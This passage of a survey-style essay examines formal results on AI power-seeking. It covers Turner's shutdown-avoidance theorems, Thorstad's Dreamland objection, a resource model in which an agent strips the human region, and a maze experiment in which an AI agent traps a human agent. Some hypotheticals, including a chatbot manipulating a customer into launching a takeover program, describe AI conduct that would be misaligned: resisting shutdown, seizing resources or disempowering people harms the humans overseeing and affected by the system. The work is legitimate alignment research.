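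Laidlaw and colleagues wanted to explain when reinforcement learning succeeds, so their summary of each BRIDGE environment lists its states, actions, time limit and several measures of difficulty. It doesn't list the number of exits from each state or the end states an agent can reach. Anyone with the transition tables could calculate the exits. End states are harder to identify because the time limit cuts off the long run, so a final state may be a death or just the place where the agent was when time ran out.

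### Regions behind gates

BRIDGE also contains indirect evidence about gates. For each environment, Laidlaw and colleagues calculated an upper bound on the number of episodes of random play needed for an even chance of trying every action in every state. One MiniGrid world, in which the agent needs a key to open a door, has 9,240 states and a bound of about 10¹⁵ episodes. Another, with a chain of four rooms, has only 5,700 states and the same six actions, but its bound is about 10⁴³.

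Several doors in a row would produce such a difference, since a random agent has to get through all of them. But the bound depends on the state-action pair the agent is least likely to try, so one remote corner that is hard to reach within the time limit can make the bound large, even if hardly anything lies beyond the doors.

*Sequencing Chess* (2016) suggests that chess positions form pockets. The study sampled pairs of positions 5 to 50 single moves into a game and looked for short routes from one to the other. Positions within a pocket were about 20 moves apart on average, and positions from real games lay inside such pockets. A chess player checked some of the routes by hand and found an error of about 10%, and up to about 20% for some pairs.

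Chess has one-way moves, since no player can take back a capture or a pawn move. But a route between two positions includes the moves of both sides, so neither player can follow it unless the other cooperates. The study also estimates the relative size of the pockets with a random-graph model that makes every connection equally likely. This model doesn't allow for hubs, and the study doesn't count the final positions that lie beyond each pocket.

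### Hubs without power laws

Chemistry provides the best evidence of a state graph with hubs. A small cluster of atoms has many stable arrangements, and it can pass from one to another by crossing an energy barrier. *The network topology of a potential energy landscape* (Doye, 2002) treats the arrangements as points and the passages between them as connections. Doye found 4,196 arrangements for a cluster of 14 atoms, and the one with the lowest energy connects directly to 76% of them. He reported that the number of connections per arrangement follows a power law in the tail, with an exponent of 2.78.

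Morgan, Mehta and Wales (2017), in *Properties of Kinetic Transition Networks for Atomic Clusters and Glassy Solids*, tested this claim with better statistics. They mapped clusters with a different force between the atoms and could reject a power law for eight of the ten largest. In the other two, the fit covered too few arrangements to be reliable. They also reanalysed Doye's 14-atom cluster, where the test couldn't reject a power law but couldn't favour it over a log-normal distribution either. (A log-normal distribution also produces a few very large values, but they become rare faster.)

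A graph can have hubs even if its degree distribution doesn't follow a power law. Morgan and colleagues rejected a power law for one 13-atom cluster, but more than a third of its 1,478 arrangements connect directly to the one with the lowest energy. That hub would matter to an agent choosing a route through the graph, whichever formula fits the tail of the distribution.

| Environment | States | Average exits | Most exits | Can the agent always get back? |
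|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sliding puzzle, 2 × 3 | 360 | 2.3 | 3 | yes |
| Nine robots on a grid | 362,880 | 26 | 26 | yes |
| Picture cubes, 3 × 2 | 47,775,744 | 10 | 10 | yes |
| Ms. Pac-Man, ten seconds | 1,850,000 | unknown | at most 9 | no |
| Cluster of 14 atoms | 4,196 | about 29 | about 3,200 | yes |

The cluster is the only environment in the table with a large hub, but it isn't much like an agent's environment. Atoms don't choose where to go, and every passage runs in both directions. If an agent could steer the cluster, the agent's POWER would become the same in every arrangement as γ approached 1. Doye also points out that hubs disappear when something limits the possible moves. Atoms joined in a chain, for example, show no power-law tail, because many rearrangements would break the chain.

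The argument about molecules is part of a larger dispute. A network is *scale-free* if its degree distribution follows a power law, and many network researchers have claimed that most real networks are scale-free. Broido and Clauset (2018), in *Scale-free networks are rare*, tested this on networks from several sciences. Only 4% showed the strongest evidence of scale-free structure, and 52% showed the weakest.

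In *Scale-Free Networks Well Done* (2018), Voitalov, van der Hoorn and colleagues replied that real data never follow a pure power law. They used a broader definition, which requires power-law behavior only at very large degrees, and concluded that scale-free networks are not so rare. Much of the disagreement is thus about how far a network can depart from a pure power law and still count as scale-free.

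Neither side's result settles whether agents face hubs. Most of the networks in this literature are not state graphs, since a point may represent a scientific paper, a protein or a person. A degree distribution also leaves out most of what the theorems need. *Six Decades Post-Discovery of Taylor's Power Law* (2025) notes that one can randomly swap the links in a network without changing its degree distribution. In a state graph, such swaps could make all nine exits from a crossroads lead to the same end state, so a very patient agent would gain nothing from the extra exits.

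### Wealth is a distribution over people

Inequality in wealth and influence does not by itself show that a few states have far more exits than the rest, because it is measured across people rather than states. The case for heavy-tailed state graphs nevertheless often starts from the observation that a few people have far more money or followers than everyone else and can do far more with them.

Suppose an agent can have any whole number of dollars from 0 to 1,000 and can spend any whole amount it has. With 0 dollars it has one exit (spending nothing), with 1 dollar two, and with 1,000 dollars 1,001. Every number of exits from 1 to 1,001 occurs exactly once, so the richest state has only about twice the average number. This holds whether everyone in the country has the same amount or one person has nearly everything, because the graph doesn't include how money is distributed among people.

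Exits don't have to grow in proportion to wealth either. Suppose a shop has 20 different items for a dollar each, and only one of each. A customer with $1 has 21 possible purchases, counting buying nothing. A customer with $10 has 616,666, so exits at first grow much faster than wealth. A customer with $20 has 1,048,576, and having more money doesn't add any, because $20 is already enough to buy everything in the shop.

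A survey of wealth shows which states people have reached, given their choices, luck and starting points, more than which states exist. If very few people are rich, the routes to wealth may be hard to find or follow, which would make wealth less attractive to an agent that starts elsewhere. Influence is similar. A person with ten million followers can reach many people with one message, but we can't infer from this how many moves another agent would need to get into that position, or whether it could.

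Inequality among people is still weak evidence for the claim. It shows that people's situations differ greatly in money and influence, and some of these situations surely offer more options than others. But it can't show how many such states there are, how many distinct exits each has, or which outcomes can be reached only through them.

### What a direct measurement would take

No comparable map seems to exist for the websites and software that AI agents now use. The web is one of the best-known examples in the scale-free literature, but a graph of its pages and links covers only the moves an agent can make by following links. Agents can also log in, fill in forms, delete files and send messages, so two visits to the same page can be different states that lead to different next states. Song and colleagues estimated empowerment on a simulated shopping site from records of what agents did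 there, a method that neither requires nor produces a map of the site.

To make such a map, researchers would first have to decide what counts as a state. The internal data of the Atari and Procgen games in BRIDGE often contain superfluous details, so Laidlaw and colleagues found many duplicate states and had to merge them. Without a fixed rule for merging states, two teams could get different out-degrees for the same software.

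They would also have to sample, since nobody can list every state of an operating system. Morgan and colleagues had to do this for a glass-forming material, with 313,651 stable arrangements out of a far larger number. They added the connections between them in the order the original search had found them and checked whether three properties of the network settled down. All three seemed to approach a limit, but Morgan and colleagues warned that a biased search could make them settle on the wrong values. For a second material, the largest connected piece of a database of 703,827 arrangements contained only 12,905.

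Sampling is especially risky in studies of heavy tails. *Extended Scale-Free Networks* (2019) cites an earlier result that parts of scale-free networks are not themselves scale-free. A sample could therefore hide the pattern researchers were looking for.

Finally, they would need to count the end states that an agent can still reach after each choice. A program can do this easily with a full table of a deterministic environment. It groups together all states that can reach one another, finds the groups with no way out, and compares how many of these can be reached from each branch of a fork. This is much harder with a partial map, because failing to find a route back doesn't prove that there is none. For example, in the version of the fork where somebody may restart the machine, a survey that missed the arrow from X to Start would wrongly record X as a terminal state.

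## Does the answer depend on how states and goals are described?

Turner and colleagues chose to draw the fork with eight states. Someone who doesn't care where in the right room the agent ends up could merge R1 and R2 into one state, R. The result is still a valid MDP, since every move from R1 or R2 leads to R1 or R2. But after R0 the agent can now only stay in R, while in the left room it can still stay in L1 or alternate between L1 and L2. The left side therefore contains a copy of the right (with R0 swapped for L0 and R for L1) plus an extra option, so going left is now optimal for most reward functions. Merging L1 and L2 as well makes the rooms match exactly, so neither has an advantage.

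The agent's possible movements are the same in all three descriptions, but the set of goals differs because no reward function on a merged graph can give R1 and R2 different rewards.

Splitting states also changes the count, and whether it rises or falls depends on who picks among the new states. Suppose X becomes several terminal states that differ only in the number left on the machine's display. The table shows how often shutting down is optimal for an average-optimal agent when all rewards are independent and uniformly distributed between 0 and 1.

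| Versions of shutdown | Agent picks the version | Chance picks the version |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| 3 | 0.49 | 0.14 |
| 10 | 0.76 | 0.11 |
| 100 | 0.97 | 0.10 |

Shutting down is worth the best of many draws if the agent picks, but only their average if chance picks. That average is close to 1/2 and rarely beats the best state in the rooms.

### Dreamland

Thorstad turns this sensitivity into an objection. (He also objects that the theorems establish the wrong premise and are of little help in predicting how a given agent will behave.) In his Dreamland Problem, a network of states called Dreamland replaces the single shutdown state. The agent can move from any state in Dreamland to any other in one step, but it can never leave. Each state stands for a harmless internal process, such as counting sheep.

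Thorstad says that if Dreamland is large enough, its options include a copy of either room's options, so entering it is optimal for most reward functions at every discount rate. Three states are enough if the agent can also stay in each of them. One matches the entrance to a room and the other two match the inner states. For an average-optimal agent, the middle column of the table applies to Dreamland too, so with 100 states the agent goes there for 97% of reward functions.

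The objection rests on a standard that Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, calls "threat durability". To show that AI poses a significant existential risk, one must describe a way things could go wrong and also show that people can't easily fix it.

Defenders of the theorems then face a dilemma. If they accept that most agents would enter Dreamland, teaching AI systems about Dreamland is an easy fix. If they say that a sophisticated agent would see that all the states in Dreamland are much alike and value them similarly, they give up the way of counting states that made shutdown look unattractive. Thorstad has considerable sympathy for the second answer, but he argues that if an agent would treat a large network much like a single state, little follows from shutdown being a single state with a loop.

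One reply is that the theorems are conditional on the environment. Turner and colleagues proved that certain symmetries are sufficient for a tendency to seek power, and building Dreamland changes those symmetries, so it is not a counterexample to the theorems. However, this reply accepts the first half of the dilemma, so it matters whether the fix would work.

The fix would fail for many ordinary goals. An agent that gets a reward of 1 in R1 and 0 everywhere else goes right, however large Dreamland is. An agent goes to Dreamland only if its goal ranks some way of counting sheep above anything in the rooms. Most reward functions on the graph have such a ranking, but few of the goals anyone would give a machine do. This makes the fix weaker than Thorstad suggests, but it is also a reason not to read "most reward functions" as "most AI systems".

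Another reply is to describe all parts of the environment in equal detail. Suppose Dreamland is the old shutdown state plus a dial with 100 positions that the agent can still turn. If the dial works only after shutdown, shutting down is average-optimal with probability 0.97. If the agent can turn the same dial everywhere, the probability falls back to 0.24, because the number of states in each room grows by the same factor. This reply handles a Dreamland that someone creates by describing shutdown more finely than the rest of the world, but not one that engineers build with a dial that works nowhere else.

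The most natural reply is to merge similar states before counting. In reinforcement learning, the precise version of this idea is called state abstraction. *Selecting Decision-Relevant Concepts in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses an approximate form, which groups states only if each action has nearly the same value in all of them under the optimal policy.

But these values depend on the goal. All of Dreamland collapses into one state for an agent that is indifferent to sheep, but not for an agent that gets a reward only while it counts the seventh sheep. The theorems need a single graph for comparing all goals, and a rule that depends on the goal can't supply one.

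If we instead compare only goals that value every state in Dreamland equally, the count is again at least three to one against entering, as in the original fork. Thorstad is right that this result no longer follows from the shape of the graph alone. It also depends on allowing goals to value R1 and R2 differently while requiring them to value all Dreamland states equally. If goals also had to value L1, L2, R1 and R2 equally, an average-optimal agent would have no reason to prefer having more of those states available.

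### What fixes the state graph?

Turner once agreed that the theorems depend on subjective modelling choices. In *MDPs are not subjective*, he explains why he changed his mind. A trained policy takes an observation as input and produces an action, and the designer has to decide how to encode both. In a video game, for example, the observation might be the current screen and the action a number sent to the game. The encodings define an interface between the agent and the world, and the world's dynamics determine what the agent observes after each action. If the next observation depends only on the current one and the latest action, the encodings and the dynamics together fix the MDP.

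Turner again uses Pac-Man as his example. A sceptic could say that death by the red ghost is secretly "5 googolplex" different terminal states, in which case most reward functions would favour dying at once. Turner replies that this claim about the encoding is false. It would require game-over screens that the agent could tell apart and choose among, and the game doesn't have them.

This argument works well for a game whose designers have already chosen an encoding, but less well for a robot with a camera, because two identical views can have different consequences depending on what is behind the robot. Turner thinks his point also holds for such partially observable environments.

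A commenter on the post objected that the subjectivity had only moved to the choice of interface. A designer could encode Pac-Man with three states: the start, death by the red ghost, and living happily ever after. Survival and death then each lead to one end state, so most reward functions no longer favour survival. Turner answered that he wasn't claiming there was one correct encoding. To predict what an agent will do, one has to find out which encoding its designers used, which is a question of fact.

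This seems right, but it makes the tendency depend partly on design choices. Two teams could build agents for the same game, encode its states differently, and get different majorities from the theorem. The encoding also shows only which differences a goal could depend on. A camera with a million pixels distinguishes a vast number of images, but hardly any useful goal gives each image its own independent reward.

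Another commenter, pressing Turner on complexity, imagined a chatbot salesperson in a world as complicated as Earth, whose reward comes from what the customer pays. At each step the agent chooses a string of text, which appears directly in the world, so nobody can switch off its output. One string might manipulate the customer into starting a program that takes over most of the world's computers and keeps the payments coming. The commenter thought the usual arguments for instrumental convergence must apply in such a world.

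Turner denied it. He assumed that each sequence of strings leads to its own state and that nothing in the world can limit which strings the agent produces next. The graph is then the same as that of an agent writing strings into a list of empty slots. For every string there is a goal that rewards only that string, and swapping rewards turns any goal that favours one string into a goal that favours another. This holds even in a complicated world with many other actors, because none of them can add or remove options for the agent.

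Turner and the commenter were partly answering different questions. Turner weighted all goals equally, while the commenter had one goal in mind and wanted to weight goals by how likely an AI system is to have them, giving simpler goals more weight. The taking-over string could be optimal for the payment goal even if it is useless for most goals over text. Turner also accepted that if people could shut the agent off or interfere with it, the graph would no longer be regular and the theory might then imply a tendency to seek power.

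### When every history is its own outcome

The empty slots illustrate the case where a goal can depend on everything the agent has done. The count is easier to follow in a smaller example, where a controller sends a robot two signals, each either 0 or 1. If the first signal is 0, the robot switches off and ignores the second. If the first is 1, the second determines whether the robot makes a cup or a plate.

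| First signal | Second signal | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | off |
| 0 | 1 | off |
| 1 | 0 | cup |
| 1 | 1 | plate |

If the goal depends only on the result, keeping the robot on is best in two thirds of the ways to arrange three different values, as in the earlier two-door example.

If the goal depends on the whole history, including the signals, there are four outcomes, because "off after 0, 0" and "off after 0, 1" can have different values. Swapping the first row with the third and the second with the fourth turns every goal that favours switching off into one that favours staying on, and vice versa. Of the 24 ways to arrange four different values, 12 favour each first signal, so the tendency disappears.

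The advantage of staying on disappears because both branches of the tree contain the same number of histories. If the record stops when the robot switches off, there is only one history with a first signal of 0, and staying on is again best in two thirds of arrangements. Chess also has uneven branches, since the number of legal moves varies from position to position. Beal and Smith studied chess programs that give random scores to the positions at the end of their search. Programs that searched further ahead beat those that searched less far ahead. A branch with more positions at its end is more likely to contain a very high score, so deeper searches tended to lead to positions with more available moves, which are usually better in chess.

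*MDPs are not subjective* quotes a critic who imagines a student recording every action in a blog that nobody reads. If the state includes the blog, the state graph unrolls into a regular tree, and all states have equal POWER when rewards are independent and identically distributed. The critic found it absurd that an unread blog could make instrumental convergence disappear.

Turner accepted the result but didn't think it absurd. The blog adds an enormous number of goals that depend on its contents, and these outnumber the rest. The original goals remain as reward functions that ignore the blog, and they favour the same actions as before. In the robot example, two-thirds of the goals that give both "off" histories the same value still favour staying on. Turner also pointed out that a real record, such as security camera footage, stops showing the agent's choices once the agent is dead.

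The problem is harder to dismiss if the state describes every atom. The critic noted that in a deterministic world with reversible laws, the complete state preserves a record of past actions, as long as different actions have different effects. Turner agreed that an agent that observes everything in such a world is in basically the same position as one with goals over full histories. Under the most detailed physical description, counting goals may therefore reveal no tendency to seek power.

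Turner used a larger example to compare three kinds of goal. An agent sees four pixels, each black or white, and flips one at each of 50 steps. If it flips the first pixel at the first step, it "dies", and its later actions have no effect on what it sees. The table compares this move with flipping the second pixel.

| What the goal depends on | Outcomes after dying | Outcomes after surviving | Share of goals that favour survival |
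|---|---|---|---|
| Actions and observations | 4⁴⁹ | 4⁴⁹ | half |
| The final state, which repeats forever | 1 | 8 | at least 8/9 |
| All observations | 1 | 4⁴⁹ | all but about 1 in 3 × 10²⁹ |

(The shares leave out ties. Turner counts 16 final pictures after surviving, which would give 16/17. But 50 single flips always change an even number of pixels overall, so the agent can reach only eight.)

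The environment is the same in every row. The tendency is overwhelming when goals depend only on observations and vanishes when they can also depend on actions, even though the larger set includes all the observation-only goals. The 8/9 figure for state-based rewards is therefore partly a result of how MDPs represent goals.

### Goals over features

People usually reward features, such as points scored or cups of coffee delivered, instead of specifying a separate reward for every state. Turner extended the theorems to goals of this kind. A state's reward is a weighted sum of its features, and a goal's orbit contains every goal produced by rearranging its weights.

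In one example, going left leads to a triangle or a blank cell, and going right leads to a circle, a star or a blank cell. There are two end states on the left and three on the right, so the theorem about states guarantees only that at least half of reward functions favour going right. If the goal depends only on the shape, the two blank cells count as the same, leaving one shape found only on the left and two found only on the right. The guarantee then rises to two thirds.

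Coarser features can also weaken the tendency. If the only features are "alive" and "dead", the count is one to one, even if a living agent can reach a thousand end states and a dead agent only one.

A tendency over states carries over to features if relabelling and feature extraction *commute*, which means that their order makes no difference. Suppose φ swaps states and f lists the features of a state. There must then be a way σ of swapping features such that, for every state s,

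f(φ(s)) = σ(f(s)).

Shapes pass this test. Swapping the triangle's cell with the circle's and then reading off the shape gives the same result as reading off the shape first and then exchanging "triangle" with "circle".

A symmetry between states may not correspond to any permutation of the features that describe them. Suppose the features are a cell's horizontal and vertical positions, and reward is a weighted sum of the two. Going left leads to (−1, 0) and then (−1, −1), while going right leads to (1, 0) and then (1, 1). The two sides have identical state graphs, so swapping states maps one onto the other, but swapping the two coordinates can't turn −1 into 1. If both weights are −1, going left is better, and permuting the weights changes nothing because they are equal. Going left is therefore better throughout that orbit, while going right is better throughout the orbit where both weights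 are 1.

More generally, if only some goals are plausible, swapping must turn each plausible goal that favours the smaller set of options into a plausible goal that favours the larger set. Dreamland fails this test if the plausible goals are indifferent between ways of counting sheep. Swapping R1 with one state of Dreamland then turns a goal that rewards only R1 into a goal that rewards one particular way of counting sheep, which isn't plausible. The argument for avoiding shutdown has to pass the same test. Swapping X with R1 turns a goal that values being off above everything else into one that values R1 above everything else, and the graph doesn't show whether a designer who might choose the first goal might also choose the second.

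## When does it pay to gather resources, and at whose expense?

The MDP theorems compare sets of options without defining resources. Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016), in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, include resources in their model. They wanted to test Omohundro's claim that capable AI systems would amass resources, as well as two common replies, that such systems would trade with people and that they would find so much elsewhere that they would leave people alone.

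### A universe of regions

The model divides the universe into regions, each of which is in one of finitely many states. The agent holds a pool of resources, which can include energy, machines or technology. Each step works as follows:

1. The agent assigns some of its resources to regions. It can't assign the same item to two regions at once.
2. It picks an action in each region. The resources it has assigned there determine which actions are available. Halting requires none.
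3. Each region moves to a new state, which depends only on its old state and the action taken there.
4. Each region returns some resources, possibly more or fewer than it received. These go back into the pool.

The agent decides when to stop. It scores each region's final state and follows the plan with the highest total score. It is *indifferent* to a region if all the region's states have the same score.

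A *cheap lunch* is a plan for one region that gives back everything it uses at every step and at some point produces something extra. (Benson-Tilsen and Soares give the example of solar panels that repay their energy cost later. Strictly, this doesn't fit their definition, which leaves no room for a temporary loss.) They prove three theorems:

- Suppose the agent is indifferent to a region, and a cheap lunch there needs only resources that some optimal plan leaves idle. Then at least one optimal plan extracts resources from the region.
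- If the extra resources also allow a better result elsewhere than the agent could get without them, every optimal plan extracts resources from the region.
- This remains true if the agent cares about the region, as long as the improvement elsewhere is larger than any difference the region's own state could make to the score.

Their example is a universe of bits. Each bit is 0, 1 or X, where X stands for disordered matter. The agent can burn a 0 or a 1, which permanently turns it into X and yields one unit of energy. It can also use one unit to flip a 0 to a 1 or a 1 to a 0. A region's score is its number of 1s multiplied by a weight.

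Suppose there are two regions of four bits. The lab starts as 0000 and has a weight of 1. The home region, where people live, starts as 1100 and has a weight of w. Using only the lab, the agent would burn two bits and flip the other two, for a score of 2. If w is 0, it does better by burning all four bits in the home region and flipping all four in the lab, for a score of 4. Every optimal plan does this. The result for other weights is:

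| Weight of the home region | Lab at the end | Home region at the end | Total score |
|---|---|---|---|
| below 1/2 | 1111 | XXXX | 4 |
| between 1/2 and 1 | 111X | 11XX | 3 + 2w |
| above 1 | 1XXX | 1111 | 1 + 4w |

The third theorem covers the first row. Energy from the home region improves the lab's score by 2, and the home region's state can change the total by at most 4w, so the theorem applies when w is below 1/2. Between 1/2 and 1, the agent still burns the two 0s in the home region, although the theorem no longer guarantees it. People who wanted their region to stay 1100 don't get that outcome at any weight.

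This model assumes much more about the environment than the MDP theorems do. The modeller has to specify what the resources are, what they make possible and how each region produces them. Regions can affect one another only through the pool, and the score has to be a sum over regions. These assumptions allow a conclusion about acquiring resources, whereas the theorems about average-optimal policies are mainly about where an agent ends up and whether it avoids shutdown. The conclusion holds for every goal that meets the conditions, so it doesn't rely on counting the members of an orbit, but the model doesn't show how many goals meet them. Survival is also awkward to represent. The agent isn't located in any region, so the modeller has to represent its death by removing all its effective actions.

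Benson-Tilsen and Soares use the model to answer the two replies. If an agent can act everywhere at once, the existence of a larger source of energy elsewhere gives it no reason to spare a small one. It spares the small one only if extraction uses more resources than it yields. They find this implausible for Earth, where each square metre of land receives about ten million joules of sunlight a day. The agent also trades with people only as long as trade yields more than force. However, the model treats people's resistance as part of the rules for their region, so it can't be used to work out when force would take fewer resources than trade.

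### Thorstad's objections

Thorstad finds the first two theorems plausible but unsurprising. An agent that cared nothing for humanity would presumably treat it no better than he treats the coffee beans he grinds every morning, whose welfare matters little to him. But the argument for catastrophic risk needs a claim about a wide variety of agents, including those that care about people.

The third theorem covers such agents, but Thorstad says it shifts the question from which goals agents pursue to which trade-offs they make. Most agents should sometimes move resources from one place to another. He sees no argument in the theorem for the alarming claim that an agent is likely to meet, and accept, a trade-off that permanently disempowers humanity. Philosophers have long debated trade-offs between people, nations and generations, and have proposed ways to rule out the worst, such as moral constraints,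 bounded utilities and priority for the worse-off. Thorstad asks why an agent clever enough to overpower humanity would be unable to use any of them.

He also points out that the designers set the weights. If they give the home region a large weight, resources flow into it. The last row of the table supports his point, since the agent burns three of the lab's bits and none of the home region's. But the agent also overwrites the two 0s that people wanted to keep. A large weight protects people only if the designers have scored the region's states correctly. Benson-Tilsen and Soares think human preferences are too complicated for this to happen by default, and Thorstad objects that they don't argue for this claim in enough detail.

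One of his suggested fixes is to have the agent estimate the probability that people would judge an act non-catastrophic, and multiply the act's utility by that probability. Suppose w is 0 and the agent's estimate is 0.1 for any plan that takes energy from the home region, and 1 for using only the lab. Stripping the home region is then worth 0.4 and using only the lab is worth 2, so the agent leaves the home region alone. If its estimate for stripping were above 0.5, it would strip the region.

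Benson-Tilsen and Soares don't appear to have published a reply. Their paper recommends either not building powerful maximisers or giving them a goal with the right incentives towards the regions where people live. Thorstad's fixes are examples of these two approaches. How hard they are to carry out remains in dispute, and the theorems don't bear on that.

### Fuel as part of the state

Turner and colleagues conjecture in their discussion that when γ is close to 1, optimal policies tend to accumulate resources to the detriment of other agents, but they proved no theorem about accumulating resources.

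An MDP can represent a resource as a variable in the state. For example, being at a depot with an empty tank and being there with a full tank are separate states. Fuel is useful because the agent can reach more states with a full tank than with an empty one.

Suppose an agent is at the depot with an empty tank. It can walk to one of two nearby end states, or spend d steps filling the tank and then choose among those two and 18 distant ones. (Leftover fuel evaporates, so an end state records only the place.) The end states have independent rewards, uniform between 0 and 1, and all other states give 0. Filling the tank is optimal if the best distant reward, multiplied by γᵈ for the delay, is higher than the better of the two nearby rewards. With n nearby end states and m distant ones, the probability of this is

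m/(m + n) × γⁿᵈ.

Here, filling the tank is optimal with probability 0.9 × γ²ᵈ, where d is the number of steps it takes and γ is the discount factor. This probability is above half for up to 29 steps at γ = 0.99, but only for up to two steps at γ = 0.9. A risk of explosion has the same effect as delay. If the agent is patient enough that delay doesn't matter, but an explosion while filling the tank would leave it with no reward, filling is optimal more than half the time only if the risk is below about 25%.

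An agent that has reason to gather some fuel doesn't always have reason to gather more. Suppose each tank takes five steps to fill, γ is 0.99, and a second tank would open another 20 end states. Filling the first tank is optimal with probability 0.81. For an agent that already has the first, filling the second is optimal with probability only 0.18, because the best of 20 uniform rewards is already close to the maximum. With the heavy-tailed Pareto rewards used earlier, that probability rises to about 0.47. How often it is optimal to keep accumulating therefore depends on how common very large rewards are.

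In Benson-Tilsen and Soares's model, by contrast, delay carries no penalty, because only the final state counts and the agent can take any number of steps. This helps explain why their agent uses up almost everything.

How much POWER a resource adds also depends on whether the agent can replace it. If the depot has no pump, a full tank gives a POWER of 0.95 and an empty one 0.67. If the agent can refill in five steps, the difference is at most 0.05 at γ = 0.99, by the bound on states separated by a few steps that are certain to succeed. A patient agent therefore gains little POWER from a stockpile that it could rebuild at any time.

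### Does one agent's power reduce another's?

A second agent may need the same fuel. If the depot has only one full tank and no pump, the first agent's gain is the second agent's loss. The second agent loses very little if there is a pump that works for everyone, and nothing if the resource is a map that both can copy. The single-agent theorems don't distinguish these cases, because they treat other agents as part of the environment's transitions. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that they don't yet formally understand when or why POWER-seeking policies disempower others.

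Tarsney gives an example in which power isn't scarce. A group of friends is ordering a pizza. They all prefer mushrooms and green peppers, but if anyone suggested something else, the others would go along with it. Each friend can therefore bring about any possible order with certainty, so they all have absolute power in Tarsney's sense at the same time.

This changes once the friends want different toppings and stop deferring. One of them has the power to get a particular pizza only if the others lack the power to prevent it. Tarsney concludes that power must be at least partly rivalrous in such cases, but leaves the exact conditions open.

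In *Generalizing POWER to multi-agent games*, Stavrianos and Turner (2021) consider the extreme case of a *constant-sum game*, in which the players' rewards always add up to the same number. They define a player's POWER as the best expected reward the player could get with everyone else's strategy held fixed, averaged over the player's possible goals. They prove that the sum of the players' POWER is at least that number, and equals it only at a *Nash equilibrium*, where no player can do better by changing strategy alone.

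For example, suppose two players each show heads or tails. One wins a point if the coins match, and the other wins it if they differ. If both always show heads, each has a POWER of 1, because the first is already winning and the second could win by switching to tails. The total is 2, although there is only one point to win. If both choose at random with equal probability, neither can raise their expected score above 1/2 by changing strategy, and the total falls to 1. Stavrianos and Turner make the same point about chess, where two beginners can both have the power to win because an expert playing in place of either one would beat the other.

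Turner said in the comments that the theorem surprised him because he had expected total POWER to be constant whatever the players did. Another commenter found it fairly obvious that better play by one side leaves less for the other. The theorem makes precise how competition can become tighter as players improve, but it assumes completely opposed interests and covers a single round of simultaneous choices, with no resources to build up.

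*Game theoretic alignment in terms of attainable utility*, a follow-up, places constant-sum games at one end of a scale and games in which all players receive the same reward at the other. Stavrianos and Turner suspected that in same-reward games every player has as much POWER as in the best case, but this is true only if the players coordinate. Suppose two friends want to meet. Meeting at a café is worth 1 to both, meeting at a station 0.5, and missing each other 0. If each expects the other at the station, neither can do better than 0.5 alone, even though their goals are identical.

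### Two agents in a maze

Most pairs of agents are neither perfectly opposed nor perfectly aligned. Harris and Suo (2022), in *Instrumental convergence*, studied two agents with unrelated goals in a 31-cell maze. Agent H represents a human and agent A a powerful AI. They first trained H to pursue many different goals before A had learned anything. They then froze H's policies and trained A against each of them, assuming that an AI learns so much faster than people that human behavior is effectively fixed. They then calculated both agents' POWER for every combination of positions. H's POWER here is the reward it gets from its frozen policies once A is present, so it is no longer an average of optimal values.

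| | γ = 0.1 | γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| Agents can share a cell (961 states) | −0.54 | −0.32 |
| Agents can't share a cell (930 states) | −0.45 | −0.45 |

The numbers are correlations between H's POWER and A's POWER across the states. All are negative, so positions that give one agent more POWER tend to give the other less. On a smaller 3 × 3 grid, the correlation was about −0.5, and it rose to zero only when the agents' rewards had a correlation of about 0.2.

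Banning shared cells made the conflict milder between short-sighted agents and worse between far-sighted ones. At γ = 0.1, both agents had less POWER when they stood next to each other, because they got in each other's way, so they had a common interest in keeping apart. At γ = 0.99, A had the most POWER where it could trap H in a dead-end corridor. Evidence of this option appeared fairly abruptly as γ rose above 0.9.

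Harris describes such agents as "emergently competitive" and calls the results direct experimental evidence for instrumental convergence. The evidence is weaker where the agents can share cells, because they can't obstruct each other. A's position can then affect H only because H's reward depends on where both agents are. If each agent's reward depended only on its own cell, its POWER would depend only on its own position, and the correlation across all 961 states would be exactly zero. The conflict in the first row therefore comes from giving each agent goals about the other's position.

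The corridor is better evidence, because blocking it removes options that H would otherwise have. But H can't learn to stay out of the corridor, since its policies were fixed before A became a threat. Gladstone AI, the company where Harris and Suo did this work, has released the code, so other researchers could test a human who adapts, or agents whose rewards depend only on their own cells.

Li and Dennis warn in *The Benefits of Power Regularization in Cooperative Reinforcement Learning* that even when agents share a goal, training them only for joint reward can concentrate power in one agent. If that agent fails or turns hostile, every other agent's reward can collapse. They propose explicitly discouraging this concentration during training. *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025) goes further and makes human power the AI's objective, including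 the balance of power between people and AI systems. An AI with that objective would count a loss of human power against an action, whereas the agent in the maze ignores H's options when it blocks the corridor.

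## Do the results hold for goals that are not sums of rewards?

Every theorem so far restricts the form of the agent's goals. In an MDP the agent adds up rewards over time, and in Benson-Tilsen and Soares's model it adds up scores over regions. Many goals fit neither form. Suppose a traveller who will pass two museums prefers visiting both or neither to visiting just one. If each museum has its own reward, the second museum's reward must be positive for the traveller to prefer both museums to the first alone, but negative for the traveller to prefer neither museum to the second alone. A sum of rewards can represent this goal only if the states also record which museums the traveller has visited, and adding that record changes the state graph and therefore the count of goals.

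Some philosophers use decision trees instead. A decision tree has points where the agent chooses, points where chance determines what happens next, and a final outcome at the end of each branch. The agent can assign any utilities to the outcomes and maximises expected utility, the average utility weighted by probability. Tarsney uses finite trees with at least three possible outcomes. He grants that expected utility maximisation is a substantial assumption, but it concerns how the agent pursues its goals, not what they are.

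### Goals drawn at random

Tarsney calls a utility function *randomly generated* if it comes from a probability distribution that meets three conditions:

- *Symmetric*: swapping utilities between outcomes doesn't change how likely a utility function is.
- *Regular*: every region of possible utility functions that has a positive volume also has a positive probability.
- *Almost surely non-uniform*: the probability that the agent is indifferent between all outcomes is zero.

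The symmetry condition plays the same role as orbits in the work of Turner and colleagues. The distribution is otherwise unrestricted, so most agents might, for example, like only one outcome or dislike only one.

Suppose an agent with such a utility function chooses between two positions, and some relation ranks one above the other. The relation is *weakly* convergent if the agent is at least as likely to choose the higher-ranked position as the lower one, *strictly* convergent if it is more likely to choose the higher-ranked position, and *absolutely* convergent if it chooses that position with probability 1. Each property must hold for every distribution that meets the three conditions.

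### Four ways to have more power

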